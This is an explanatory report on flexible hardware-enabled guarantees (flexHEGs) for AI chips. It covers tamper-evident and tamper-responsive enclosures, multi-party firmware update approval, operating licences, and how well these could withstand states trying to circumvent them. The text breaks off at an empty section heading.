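# What the flexHEG Reports Claim about Resisting Tampering by States

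## The proposal, the reports and the attackers they consider

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) are a proposed security system for AI chips, the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence models. A chip fitted with one could prove to outsiders how its owner had used it, or could block uses that break an agreed rule. The outsiders would often be rival governments, so the system's usefulness depends heavily on how well it could withstand a state that owns the chip and wants to break the protection. The flexHEG reports set resistance to states as a requirement, but they do not demonstrate a device that meets it. Their detailed argument is for the more modest claim that engineering, inspections and espionage together could make an attack too costly and too risky for most states to attempt.

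### What the device would do

The design puts an AI chip, its memory and a small second processor inside a protective casing called the secure enclosure. The second processor, called the guarantee processor (the "secure processor" in the 2024 documents), sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world. It can read what goes in and out, encrypt it, and sign statements about it with a secret key held on the device. Ideally, it would be open source and simple enough for outside experts to audit. This would be harder to achieve for the AI chip because its design is a trade secret.

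Suppose two states agree not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computation. Training runs on thousands of chips at once. Each guarantee processor would count the arithmetic operations behind an intermediate result and pass the result on with a signed receipt for the count. Adding up the counts gives the total for the finished model. The processors could then sign a single claim that the total stayed under the limit, without revealing the total or anything else about the model.

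A neutral inspector could do the same job, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is extremely difficult to find one that all the major powers would trust with such access. The rivals also can't open their laboratories to each other, because that would expose secrets and might speed up the race by handing over technology. The device is meant to take the place of the missing inspector.

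The same hardware could also enforce rules. The guarantee processor could block a forbidden training run, or stop the AI chip from working at all unless it has a current operating licence, a signed permission that expires. A group of states could jointly control the rules, and a change would take effect only if enough of them signed it.

All of this depends on the enclosure, because an owner who could open it without consequence might copy the signing key and forge statements, or disconnect the guarantee processor and run the AI chip without restriction.

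### Who wrote what

The concept came from David "davidad" Dalrymple, a researcher at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Five documents develop it, and two of them have almost the same title. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, version 1.2, is a memo of a few pages, dated August 2024, with no listed authors. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* is a much longer interim report, dated 23 August 2024, by James Petrie, Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Nora Ammann and Dalrymple of ARIA.

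ARIA then commissioned a three-part series, dated April 2025 and posted to the preprint server arXiv that June. The same four people wrote Part I, the overview. Part II, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), by Petrie and Aarne, covers the engineering. Part III, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), by Aarne and Petrie, covers treaties and other uses between states. Because ARIA commissioned the series and two of its authors are affiliated with ARIA, the reports are best read as the proposers' own case.

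Dalrymple originally envisioned a chip that would enforce an internationally agreed set of rules entirely by itself, with no software bugs and no physical way in, according to an appendix to Part I. No authority would need reports from the chip or even need to know who owned it. Petrie and colleagues came to think key aspects of this were infeasible, at least for early versions, partly because it requires trust in essentially flawless tamper protection. They saw no way to justify such trust before the technology had been widely used. They therefore expect occasional physical inspections, which require inspectors to know where the chips are. In the 2024 memo, one selling point had been that the chips would need no registries or human inspections.

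### How much resistance the authors ask for

The memo has the strictest wording. It requires that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check", even by highly sophisticated physical tampering, without leaving the device permanently inoperable. Its reasoning is that if one violation can lead to a catastrophe, punishment afterwards may be worthless, so every player needs confidence that no other player is technically able to break the rules.

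In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues ask for chips that are robust to tampering even by "state-level adversaries". In their list of technical objectives, they write that circumvention would ideally not be feasible even for someone with the device in hand, but that a "somewhat easier goal" is to make it so costly per device that it is not worthwhile. These standards are quite different, and "robust to state-level adversaries" can mean either.

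The Survival and Flourishing Fund soon backed the easier one. Its call for research proposals, *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), builds on the memo and the interim report. It accepts that states might carry out successful physical attacks, so long as the cost makes them unattractive. Training a frontier model took tens of thousands of chips at the time, so an attack that needs expensive work on every chip, and often fails, would be hard to repeat on enough chips to matter.

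In *flexHEG*, a talk given on 8 February 2025, Dalrymple (2025) returned to the strict version. He used "flexHEG" as the name for a set of requirements, so a chip that does not meet them is not a flexHEG. One requirement is that a governing authority can rely on its limits on what the chip will compute, whatever the owner tries, even if foreign governments covertly help the owner. He granted that anyone can crush a machine or slice it open, but said that a chip attacked in this way "should fail bricked", unable to compute and with no readable data left. He thought this possible, though he called protection against physical and electromagnetic attack "less clearly possible" than software without exploitable bugs.

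Both standards remain in the 2025 series. In Part I, Petrie and colleagues want enclosures that could resist even highly motivated nation states. In Part II, Petrie and Aarne accept a system secure enough that getting round it would not be worthwhile "for most actors in most circumstances". They compare this with the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made secret violations less worthwhile without perfect verification. The convention is a poor precedent because it has no inspection regime of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a very large secret weapons programme after signing it.

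None of these statements describes a working device. The interim report mentions a proof of concept, which a parallel project was building from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, but Petrie and colleagues say it was not intended to meet all the security requirements.

### Covert and overt attackers

How hard the requirement is to meet depends on what the attacker will risk. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect not to be detected, from overt adversaries, who are willing to break the rules openly. In an appendix on threats, they apply this distinction to four situations. Besides physical tampering, they consider attackers who exploit a firmware bug, find a loophole in the rules as coded, use a backdoor planted during design or manufacture, secretly link clusters that are supposed to be separate, or steal the keys that authorise devices.

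| Situation | Attacker | Resources | Devices to defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | An AI developer, covert | A small circle of trusted employees, with physical or cloud access to the chips | A few that it could report as lost; more only if the tampering is hard to detect |
| Treaty verification | A state, covert | Possibly hundreds of specialists, and perhaps a part in designing or making the devices | From one to a large number, depending on the aim |
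| Treaty enforcement | A state, covert or overt | If overt, possibly thousands of technical experts | Thousands or millions to escape licensing; perhaps one to steal data |
| Protection of AI systems from theft | Outsiders or rogue employees | Not specified; an insider already has access | Perhaps one |

In the domestic case, the fear of whistleblowers keeps the conspiracy small. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen's as one of the larger known deceptions of this type. Dozens of employees there helped modify cars so that they wrongly passed emissions tests.

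A state cheating on treaty verification is covert almost by definition, since a government that had openly abandoned the treaty would have no reason to fake compliance. It can still work on a much larger scale than a company, because its security services routinely run secret operations. It may also have helped to design the device. Petrie and Aarne imagine a state steering the enclosure towards a design that is vulnerable to one particular laser attack, and they admit that such flaws may be very hard to guard against with confidence. In Part III, Aarne and Petrie treat the participating states as the primary attackers, who will presumably know how the oversight works.

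According to Aarne and Petrie, the number of chips such a state would have to compromise depends on its purpose. It would need a large number to get round limits on developing new models. A few would be enough to break rules on fine-tuning a model (training it further for some purpose) or on deploying it, though only at small scale. Getting a powerful model out of the protected system might require compromising only one device.

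Enforcement adds another kind of attacker, a state that tampers openly and can keep its experts on the problem for as long as it likes. If they find a flaw in the guarantee logic, they may be able to exploit it across the country's whole stock of chips. A hardware flaw is harder to exploit at that scale. Petrie and Aarne say that whether it can be done depends on how often the modification succeeds, whether the equipment is available, and how much time and money each chip takes. They also warn that a state could plant a backdoor to sabotage other countries' chips, either all at once or through subtle errors like those caused by Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

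In the theft case, the owner wants the protection to hold. The argument from cost per device is weak here, because the weights of a frontier model (the learned numbers that make it work) could be worth more to a rival than almost any sum it might spend on opening one chip.

### Discovery afterwards or response at once

Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure, which lets an inspector tell afterwards whether somebody breached it, is enough for checking past use. A state that cheats covertly gains only while other states believe its signed statements. If inspectors find breached enclosures, the other states will stop believing the statements and the cheating state faces retaliation, so the risk of discovery deters tampering. A state that no longer wants to submit to checks has no need to tamper, because it can stop supplying statements, though the others will notice.

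Tamper evidence works much better against large-scale cheating than against small-scale cheating. Suppose inspectors examine one chip in a hundred, picked at random, and can always tell if a chip they examine has been opened. A state that has opened 500 chips has less than a 1 percent chance of escaping notice, while a state that has opened one chip has a 99 percent chance. Tamper evidence is therefore far better suited to enforcing a cap on big training runs than to keeping a model from leaking.

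Tamper-evident enclosures are not enough to enforce rules about future use against a state that openly breaks them. Suppose a state's chips need a new operating licence every three months, and the state walks out of the treaty. Its partners withhold the licence, but its engineers can open the enclosures, disconnect the guarantee processors and carry on training. Inspectors, if any are still in the country, would learn from the broken seals only what the government has already announced. Petrie and Aarne therefore require a tamper-responsive enclosure for such commitments, which senses a breach as it happens and permanently disables the AI chip before the attacker can get round the guarantee logic or extract the keys.

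Even a perfect response would bind the state only as far as it depends on these chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that where only some data centres have the mechanism, an actor willing to break the rules openly would also be willing to move its work to ordinary hardware. Fitting flexHEGs to all new data-centre chips would make this harder, but Petrie and colleagues acknowledge in Part I that a state that can make its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing them without the mechanism.

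## How the enclosure is meant to reveal or answer tampering

For a tamper-evident enclosure, Petrie and Aarne would start with the methods inspectors use to monitor nuclear material, mainly seals that show signs of opening and cameras that run around the clock. They expect these to be fairly simple to adapt. Data centres typically have cameras already, and an enclosure that only has to record a breach probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. In Part I, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the first real systems might rely heavily on locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras.

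### Seals, cameras and inspections

Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seal designs. They argue that it would still probably be difficult to defeat the seals on a large fraction of the chips in a data centre without anyone noticing, especially if the chips had several different kinds of protection. Elsewhere in Part II they claim that tampering with a large number of devices "could not go undetected", but their argument supports only the weaker claim.

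Inspectors who sometimes miss a tampered chip can still catch large-scale cheating. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips, and inspectors examine 300 at random and detect tampering in half of the tampered chips they examine. If the state has altered 1,000 chips, each inspection has a 1 percent chance of selecting an altered chip and a 0.5 percent chance of exposing one. The chance that all 300 inspections find nothing is 0.995 to the power of 300, or about 22 percent, so the inspectors have about a 78 percent chance of at least one detection. If the state has altered only 10 chips, that chance falls to about 1.5 percent, and the inspectors would have to examine about 28,000 chips to raise it back to 78 percent.

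This calculation assumes that inspectors miss tampering only by chance. But a state might find a way to open the enclosure that their methods never detect, and then examining more chips would not help. That is a good reason to combine different kinds of seals and sensors. Cameras need protection too, because those already in a data centre belong to the owner, who might alter the footage.

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is more optimistic about guarded sites. In ordinary computer security, one successful breach defeats the defender, but here a covert adversary loses if inspectors catch it once. The post suggests that cheap enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections could give the defender the advantage. This view comes from a three-week research sprint and assumes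 that the inspectors can tolerate a secret leak of a few kilobits per second.

Repairs are another problem because they give the owner an excuse to open equipment. Petrie and Aarne therefore want maintenance rules that stop anyone from using a repair to disguise tampering. They estimate that adapting existing methods to AI chips would take 2 to 10 person-years and could produce "a minimal level of tamper evidence" within one to three years. Ideally, an outside team would then try to defeat the adapted methods.

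### Sensing a breach and disabling the chip

The interim report by Petrie and colleagues describes a tamper-responsive enclosure with a thin conductor winding through its wall. A circuit continuously measures the conductor's electrical properties, which change if the conductor breaks. Another option is to send radio waves through the inside of the enclosure and measure changes in how they travel, although the developers of the prototype cited in the report had tested it only with metallic probes. Extra sensors can check for radiation, lasers, voltage disturbances, and abnormal or rapidly changing temperatures. Several sensors could each trigger the response independently, so an attacker could not prevent it by disabling a single part.

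The sensors need a battery so that they keep working when someone unplugs the chip. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, the 2024 memo, includes a circuit that needs power to hold back the self-destruct charge, so losing both the external power and the battery would set it off. This would stop an attacker from disabling the response by cutting the power, but a flat battery could destroy a very expensive chip. Chips might therefore have to travel with their own power supply. Petrie and colleagues note that it may be better to put the battery outside the enclosure if it will need replacing.

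Once a sensor detects a breach, the device erases its secret keys so that nobody can use them to sign false statements or decrypt the data they protect. In both 2024 documents, the device also permanently disables the AI chip. In Part I of the 2025 series, Petrie and colleagues keep key erasure as standard but make permanent disablement optional. That fits their greater emphasis on verification, since a chip without its keys can't prove anything to a treaty partner. But the chip may still be able to compute, so erasure alone would not stop an overt adversary from using it.

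In Part II, Petrie and Aarne compare three ways of disabling the chip. Two of them also appear in the interim report.

| Method | How it disables the chip | Strength | Use on existing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antifuses | Thousands or millions of one-time switches across the chip close for good, and the circuits cannot work once they have | Highly effective, if nobody finds a quick way to repair the switches | No, because they have to be part of the chip's design |
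| Capacitor discharge | A stored charge sends excessive voltage through critical parts | Permanent damage to vulnerable circuits | Yes, with fairly simple additional circuits |
| Nanothermite | A reactive material on the chip's surface burns and destroys critical parts | Leaves the chip unambiguously dead, but is more experimental | Needs no new chip design, but the maker would have to add it during packaging |

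Antifuses look like the best of these for resisting a state, but they would take the longest to deploy. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development. The interim report also leaves open whether automated equipment could repair antifuses quickly. If so, a state might be able to restore its disabled chips in bulk.

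*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) also relies on changes throughout the chip, with many small security blocks guarding its computing and data paths. An attacker would have to get past several of these blocks. The paper covers the case of a state that openly tries to unlock its chips, and still lists secure enclosures among the defences against physical tampering.

Capacitors and nanothermite could be ready sooner. Petrie and Aarne give no test results for either, but others have begun to experiment with destroying GPUs. A talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, covered the development and testing of a GPU self-destruct mechanism made from commercially available products. The speakers wanted a practical response to tampering that a manufacturer could package with the chip.

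All of these methods make false alarms expensive. If one chip in a thousand destroyed itself by mistake each year, a fleet of 100,000 would lose 100. An enemy who could trigger the response remotely could cause far greater losses. To prevent remote triggering, Petrie and colleagues want the detection and response mechanisms to be self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor.

For early systems, the flexHEG reports suggest a makeshift alternative in which the device wipes its memory and, optionally, the code it needs to start up. The weakness is that the owner might get another copy of that code.

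### Keys that depend on the enclosure

Enclosures based on a physically unclonable function (PUF) have a similar weakness. A PUF turns small, random differences between manufactured parts into a secret key. Engineers normally build one from components such as memory cells, but Petrie and Aarne suggest using the electrical properties of a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall. The device would measure the mesh to recreate its key, so damage to the wall would corrupt the measurements and the device would lose the key.

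Unlike a stored key with an alarm, this approach needs no battery, and an attacker can't find the key by passively scanning the device. The key is more exposed when the device recreates it for use, so Petrie and Aarne suggest a layout in which an attacker would have to destroy the PUF to reach the relevant circuits.

They also say that a PUF might not be enough. Generating the key might take seconds, while active sensors can respond in closer to milliseconds, so some attacks could succeed before the device detected them. Adding active sensors would solve this, but the device would then need a battery again.

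The other limit matters most when the device has to enforce rules. Losing the key stops the device from signing statements, but it stops the AI chip from working only if the key protects something the chip needs to run, such as its firmware (the low-level code that operates it). If every chip of the same type uses the same firmware, an attacker who obtains one unprotected copy can get all the disabled chips working again, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy. A PUF is therefore much more convincing as a way to protect signatures than as a way to keep a state from using its own chips.

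### The record of certified devices

The best public evidence for tamper-responsive enclosures comes from cryptographic coprocessors, small devices that store keys and use them to encrypt or sign data. The US government certifies these devices under the FIPS 140 standard, whose highest rating is level 4. Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale as of April 2025, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, and wrote that nobody had publicly broken any of them.

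This is encouraging, but weaker evidence than it sounds. Little public information exists about how the devices protect themselves, which makes them harder for independent researchers to assess. An intelligence agency that had broken one would also have good reason to keep that secret. Petrie and Aarne say it is unclear how well the devices would hold up against state-backed attackers.

The reports also note that researchers broke an older IBM coprocessor. Researchers at the University of Cambridge extracted a key from the device, the IBM 4758, by exploiting its software, without having to defeat the casing. The attack is therefore weak evidence against physical enclosures, but it shows that a good enclosure can't protect a key if the software inside leaks it.

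Much of the sensing technology could carry over to AI chips. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues identify three differences that would require further work: GPUs give off much more heat, their connections may be more extensive or delicate, and their high temperatures may disrupt the calibration of the tamper sensors.

### Heat, cables and repairs

An Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, and all of that heat has to get out of the enclosure. One option is to run the enclosure wall between the chip and its cooling plate. The interim report has a simple calculation for this case, using a wall of solid copper 2 centimetres thick. The temperature difference across the wall is

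ΔT = (P × L) / (A × k)

where P is the heat flow, L is the thickness of the wall, A is the area of the chip and k is the thermal conductivity of copper. With 700 watts, 0.02 metres, 820 square millimetres and 401 watts per metre per degree, the difference is about 42 °C. If the outside of the wall were at 20 °C, the chip would be at about 62 °C.

A GPU can run at that temperature, but the calculation leaves out the hardest part, which is making the wall sense a breach while still conducting heat. Solid copper can't sense a breach. A conductive mesh can, but it needs electrical insulation, and common plastic insulators conduct heat very badly. By the same formula, a 0.1 mm layer of ordinary plastic would add roughly 300 °C. Petrie and Aarne say that a wall in this position has to be very thin and very good at conducting heat.

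The other option is to put the cooling plate inside the enclosure, but then the heat has to leave through the wall some other way. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through without leaving a straight path inside, with radio sensing to detect changes in its shape. For liquid cooling, pipes could pass through a similar protective layer, or a closed loop of liquid inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. The interim report says that specific designs still need thermal calculations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that adapting enclosures to AI chips may require substantial work, partly because the enclosure has to let heat out without weakening the security boundary.

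Data also has to cross the enclosure's wall. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists both cooling and the fast connections between chips as challenges for anti-tamper enclosures. Any sensitive data that leaves the enclosure needs encryption, and the computing power this takes depends on where the wall is. For an Nvidia H100, Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on the fast links to nearby chips would take about 3 percent of the chip's computing power, while encrypting the slower connection to the wider network would take about 0.5 percent. If the enclosure left the chip's memory outside, encrypting the memory traffic would take about 11 percent.

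These figures are a reason to put many chips in one large enclosure, since the fast links between the chips would not have to cross its wall. Large enclosures are also probably quicker to design, because they do not have to fit closely around a particular chip. However, an attacker who defeats a large enclosure gets every chip in it, and its larger surface has more room for flaws.

The need for repairs is a reason to keep enclosures small. Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to reopen a sealed enclosure, but AI hardware fails often. They cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. Many such faults do not require replacing a chip, but some do.

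Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of chips fail each year and that the failures are independent. An enclosure around a rack of 72 chips would then have about a 97.5 percent chance of at least one failure during the year, and staff would need to open the enclosure or do without the failed chip. If each chip had its own enclosure, they could swap out the faulty unit, as they do now.

Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so the system can keep working after a few failures. They think this would be easier in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's grid layouts, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

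### Prototypes and products since 2024

The memo set an ambitious timetable, with "compelling prototypes" expected by the end of 2025 if research efforts were consolidated. It rated the components' maturity between 2 and 6 on the 9-point technology readiness scale and aimed to bring them all to at least 7.

The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne describe in April 2025 is much more limited. It measures an AI chip's power use at high resolution from outside the chip, which could help to identify what the chip is doing, but it does not show that an enclosure can resist tampering. Their proposed research programme begins with tamper-evident enclosures. If promising approaches emerge for protecting against states that openly attack their chips, they would pursue that protection in a separate project. They suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better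 able to judge whether such protection is feasible.

At least one company, TamperSec, is working on this problem. In a recruitment post, jonathan h says that it develops secure enclosures for AI hardware and that its product prevents even nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips. That would be impressive protection, but a job advertisement is weak evidence for it.

Research on physical attacks has made the need for enclosures clearer. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* describes work by Daniel Genkin that exposed major weaknesses in trusted execution environments, the protected areas within a processor that some of the quicker versions of the flexHEG proposal would depend on. AMD's September 2026 security bulletin, *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port*, described a physical attack on an older family of its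 reprogrammable chips. The attack threatens the secrecy of a chip's configuration and requires access to the back of the silicon. AMD said those chips were not designed to resist such an attack, and advised customers at higher risk to consider tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures.

AMD has since announced chips with some of this protection built in. Sugue (2026), in *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*, reports that a second piece of silicon with sensors covers the entire back of the main one. If someone removes or tampers with this layer, the chip will not start. Processors usually shed heat through the back, so the layer is close to the thin, heat-conducting wall that Petrie and Aarne have in mind.

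The new chips fall far short of a flexHEG. AMD is marketing them for uses such as defence, critical infrastructure and data centre networking. The fastest can perform up to 369 trillion simple arithmetic operations per second, less than a fifth of what an H100 can. They therefore do not show that the same protection would work on a large AI chip, which has far more heat to remove. AMD expects to supply the first samples in the second half of 2027 and begin production in the first half of 2028.

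Demand for protected AI chips may grow in the meantime, because AI companies also want to keep their models from being stolen. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for comprehensive tamper protection on the AI chips that handle a model's weights. The protection has to cover the computing cores, since they work on unencrypted data. The standard also calls for tamper detection and allows for erasing sensitive data in response, but it leaves the choice of mechanism to a risk assessment.

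## How updates are meant to stay secure

Even if nobody could open the enclosure, an owner could change what the guarantee processor does by installing new firmware. The flexHEG reports favor allowing these updates because early firmware will probably have bugs, developers will find loopholes in the rules, and treaty partners may want different rules as AI changes. But anyone who can install firmware of their choice can switch off the guarantees or throttle a rival's chips. In Part I, Petrie and colleagues warn that whoever sets the rules can exert great power over the devices very cheaply.

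### Checking a new version

Consumer devices use digital signatures to secure firmware updates. The manufacturer signs each new version with a private key, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key before accepting the update. Petrie and Aarne would require signatures from several parties, so that no government or company could change the rules alone. Under their k-of-n approval, the device stores the public keys of n named parties and accepts an update only if at least k of them have signed it.

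Algorithm 1 in Part II gives pseudocode for this check. It first computes a hash of the firmware file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It then goes through the signatures, skipping any from a party that is not on the list or has already been counted. It tests each remaining signature against the hash and the signer's public key. The update passes as soon as k signatures are found valid, and fails if the signatures run out first.

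The pseudocode checks only whether an update is authorised. An old version with a known flaw would pass, because its signatures are still genuine. The device therefore needs rollback protection, which compares the firmware's version number with one in secure memory and rejects older versions. The version number has to be inside the signed file, or an owner could relabel old firmware as new. Expiry dates need separate checks, and no signature can show that the firmware does what the signers think it does.

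An attacker might also interfere with the signature check. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on secure boot, the feature that makes a chip check its firmware's signature when it starts. The attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the moment of the check, so that the chip accepts a bad signature. Repeating the check makes this harder, and on a flexHEG the attacker would have to get past the enclosure first.

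### Choosing how many signatures to require

Suppose nine governments hold keys and five must sign each update. A thief with five keys can forge an update that every device will accept. Because an update can change the list of signers, the forged update could remove all nine governments and leave them unable to undo it. Five governments can also block any update by refusing to sign, since only four signatures would be left.

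In general, forging an update takes k keys and blocking one takes n − k + 1 refusals. (Aarne and Petrie give the number needed to block as n − k, which is one too few.) A higher threshold makes forgery harder but obstruction easier:

| Signatures required, out of nine | Stolen keys needed to forge an update | Refusals needed to block one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, so their basic design requires every approver to sign. They point out that the most risk-tolerant approver would then largely decide how strict the rules are. The veto also creates a security problem, because a government that had secretly found a flaw in the firmware could block the patch.

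Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different updates, such as a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a setting within an agreed range. A lower threshold for security patches would fit this approach. But a patch and a rule change are both new code, and the device has no simple way to tell them apart.

### Making owners install updates

Updates can be voluntary if the device only has to prove how its owner has used it. Its signed statements identify the version of the rules they refer to, and treaty partners can reject statements that refer to an old version. Voluntary updates are not enough if the device has to enforce the rules, because an owner who dislikes the new rules can choose not to install them.

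Petrie and Aarne propose an operating licence that names a minimum firmware version. The guarantee processor stops the AI chip if the licence has expired or the firmware is too old. The licence must expire because the owner controls what reaches the device and could block an order to stop. If the owner blocks a new licence, the chip stops when the old one runs out.

This requires a clock that the owner can't slow down or set back. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues expect the battery and sensors that guard against tampering to protect the clock as well. A simple tamper-evident enclosure may have no battery, in which case it would need one for the clock. The alternative is to count the chip's working cycles, but an owner could then save up licensed time by leaving chips idle. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports to deal with this.

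Licences also let owners delay installing a patch. Suppose a device receives a three-month licence on 1 March and the approvers release a patch for a serious flaw on 2 March. The next licence will require the patched version, but the owner doesn't need that licence until 1 June and can ignore the patch until then. If the firmware is open source, the owner can also learn where the flaw is by reading the patch. Three months is long enough for a major training run. According to Petrie and Aarne, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days.

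Aarne and Petrie would start with shorter lifetimes, perhaps a month, and lengthen them as the firmware becomes more stable. Dalrymple wants authorities to be able to update the rules "every 10 minutes maybe" so that they can respond to an AI emergency. An owner could block these updates, so the device's permission to run would also have to expire every ten minutes, which means almost 13,000 renewals in 90 days. People could not review each one, so the signing would have to be automatic, and keys in constant use are easier to steal. Any interruption of more than ten minutes would stop the chips.

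Frequent renewals are also a burden for sites that keep their computers off the internet. Petrie and Aarne suggest using data diodes, which physically allow data to flow in only one direction. Licences and updates could come in, perhaps from a broadcast, without giving model weights a way out. Anyone could deliver them, because the device checks their signatures. The approvers would get no confirmation that a site had installed an update, but a device without the update would stop working when its licence expired.

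Expiry creates another danger, because every chip could stop working if the approvers can't agree on the next version. Aarne and Petrie imagine a state that finds a way around the protection on its own chips and then refuses to sign updates, shutting down everyone else's chips. They would therefore let a smaller group of approvers extend the life of the current version.

That exception is open to abuse as well. After all the approvers sign stricter rules, one of them could secretly extend the old version and keep using it in some of its data centres, where the devices could not detect that newer rules existed. Requiring more signatures for an extension would help, but would make it easier for approvers to hold the system hostage by withholding theirs. Devices could also prove to other states which version they are running, though a state might claim that chips not providing this proof had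 been lost in transit. A third idea is to keep each approver's key in a guarantee processor that cannot sign conflicting updates, but Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

### A fallback that nobody can revoke

Approvers who can withhold licences can turn off every chip in the system. To limit this power, the interim report suggests that owners could always return to a permanently approved baseline ruleset. This ruleset might restrict only the size of clusters, by letting chips exchange data quickly within a small declared group and very slowly with anything outside it. An owner who objected to new rules could then refuse them and still run smaller jobs. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights.

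But the fallback is permanently exempt from both expiry and rollback protection. Suppose it limits clusters to 100 chips, but a bug lets an owner connect 10,000. The approvers can write a patch, but an owner who wants the larger cluster can stay on the flawed version indefinitely. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that nobody could fix such a flaw without the users' cooperation. They also find it hard to decide how much the fallback should allow, since a permissive one weakens the treaty and a strict one gives owners little protection.

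In 2024, Petrie and colleagues thought that measures such as a quorum of signers or a baseline ruleset could probably deal with the threat of overreach. Aarne and Petrie are more cautious in Part III, where they call a baseline ruleset technically very challenging for early devices.

Dalrymple's alternative is to allow updates that irreversibly rule out certain future policies. Part I describes this as probably infeasible at first. It would need precise definitions of terms like "backdoor" and "kill switch", and a bottom layer of firmware that would have to be correct from the start because nobody could update it. Petrie and colleagues think the best way to protect owners is to use the devices mainly for verification, with no forced updates. That avoids the conflict but gives up the power to impose new rules on a state that rejects them.

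### Attacks that need no physical access

A state could use one firmware flaw on all its chips, which undermines the argument that attacks would cost too much per chip. Such an attack leaves the enclosure intact, so an inspector who checks only the seals will find nothing wrong.

A badly specified rule can fail even if the firmware has no bugs. Suppose the rule limits the computation used to train any one model. A developer could train several smaller networks separately, each below the limit, and send each question to the most suitable one. Petrie and colleagues accept that this could partly defeat the limit, though they expect the smaller networks to make the whole system less capable.

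A developer could also stop a run at the limit, save the model, and load it into a supposedly new run by disguising it as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would require auditors to vouch for outside data, or impose a delay before the chips could use it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month wait before each restart, a run ten times larger would take more than two years.

Some rules would depend on software that estimates what a workload is doing from its patterns. A state that openly breaks the rules could keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passed. This is riskier for a covert adversary, because inspectors could later run an improved version of the software on the old logs.

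The approvers' keys are outside the chips, so neither the enclosure nor the erasure of a device's own keys after a breach protects them from theft. Destroying keys can do as much damage as stealing them. In the five-of-nine example, an attacker who destroyed five keys would prevent all future updates, and if licences needed the same five signatures, every chip would eventually stop.

The interim report says that standard methods can protect the keys, but it lists stolen keys, deleted keys and faulty updates among the problems that need more research. Faulty updates are hard to undo because rollback protection stops owners from reinstalling the last good version. The approvers could re-release the old code under a higher version number, but only if the faulty version still accepts updates.

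### Whether the defender can win in software

To reduce these risks, Aarne and Petrie propose offering rewards for finding bugs and hiring red teams to attack the system, in addition to keeping the guarantee processor's design open and simple. They also suggest formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a precise specification, which they consider much better suited to firmware than to physical defences.

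Dalrymple goes further and says that in software "the defender just wins" when both sides are as capable as possible. His evidence is HACMS, a project that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017. He says it showed that software can be completely free of exploitable bugs. He grants that much work remains, such as verifying the drivers for Nvidia's chips.

His claim is plausible for a small program with a clear task. Algorithm 1 is only a few lines long, and a proof could show that it never accepts an update with fewer than k valid signers. But the proof would assume that the chip runs the code correctly, which a voltage attack can prevent, and it would not protect against stolen keys.

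Formal verification helps much less with the rules themselves. It can prove that the firmware enforces a limit on computation, but not that the limit keeps dangerous models from being built. Petrie and Aarne consider using a language model to look for disguised workloads, a task for which nobody has a precise specification. Dalrymple's argument therefore supports confidence in the update check more than in the whole system.

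### Signatures that have to last

All of this depends on signatures that nobody can forge. If an attacker could work out private keys from the public ones, requiring five signatures or even nine would make no difference. A powerful enough quantum computer could do this for many signature schemes in common use. Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend quantum-resistant signatures, and note that AI might speed up progress in quantum computing. Dalrymple wants hardware support for them from the start, because the chips might need it during their working lives.

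A device that started with an older signature scheme would have to use that scheme to authenticate the update replacing it, so the approvers would need to make the change before an attacker could forge their signatures.

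## Layers of defence and the attacks that could only be made costlier

A state might break the enclosure, find a firmware bug or steal the update keys. The flexHEG reports therefore propose defence in depth, which means using several protections so that defeating one is not enough. This helps more when the protections are more independent. Suppose a state has a 10 percent chance of secretly getting past each of three layers. Its chance of getting past all three is 0.1 percent if the layers fail independently, but still 10 percent if one method defeats them all.

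### Layers inside the device

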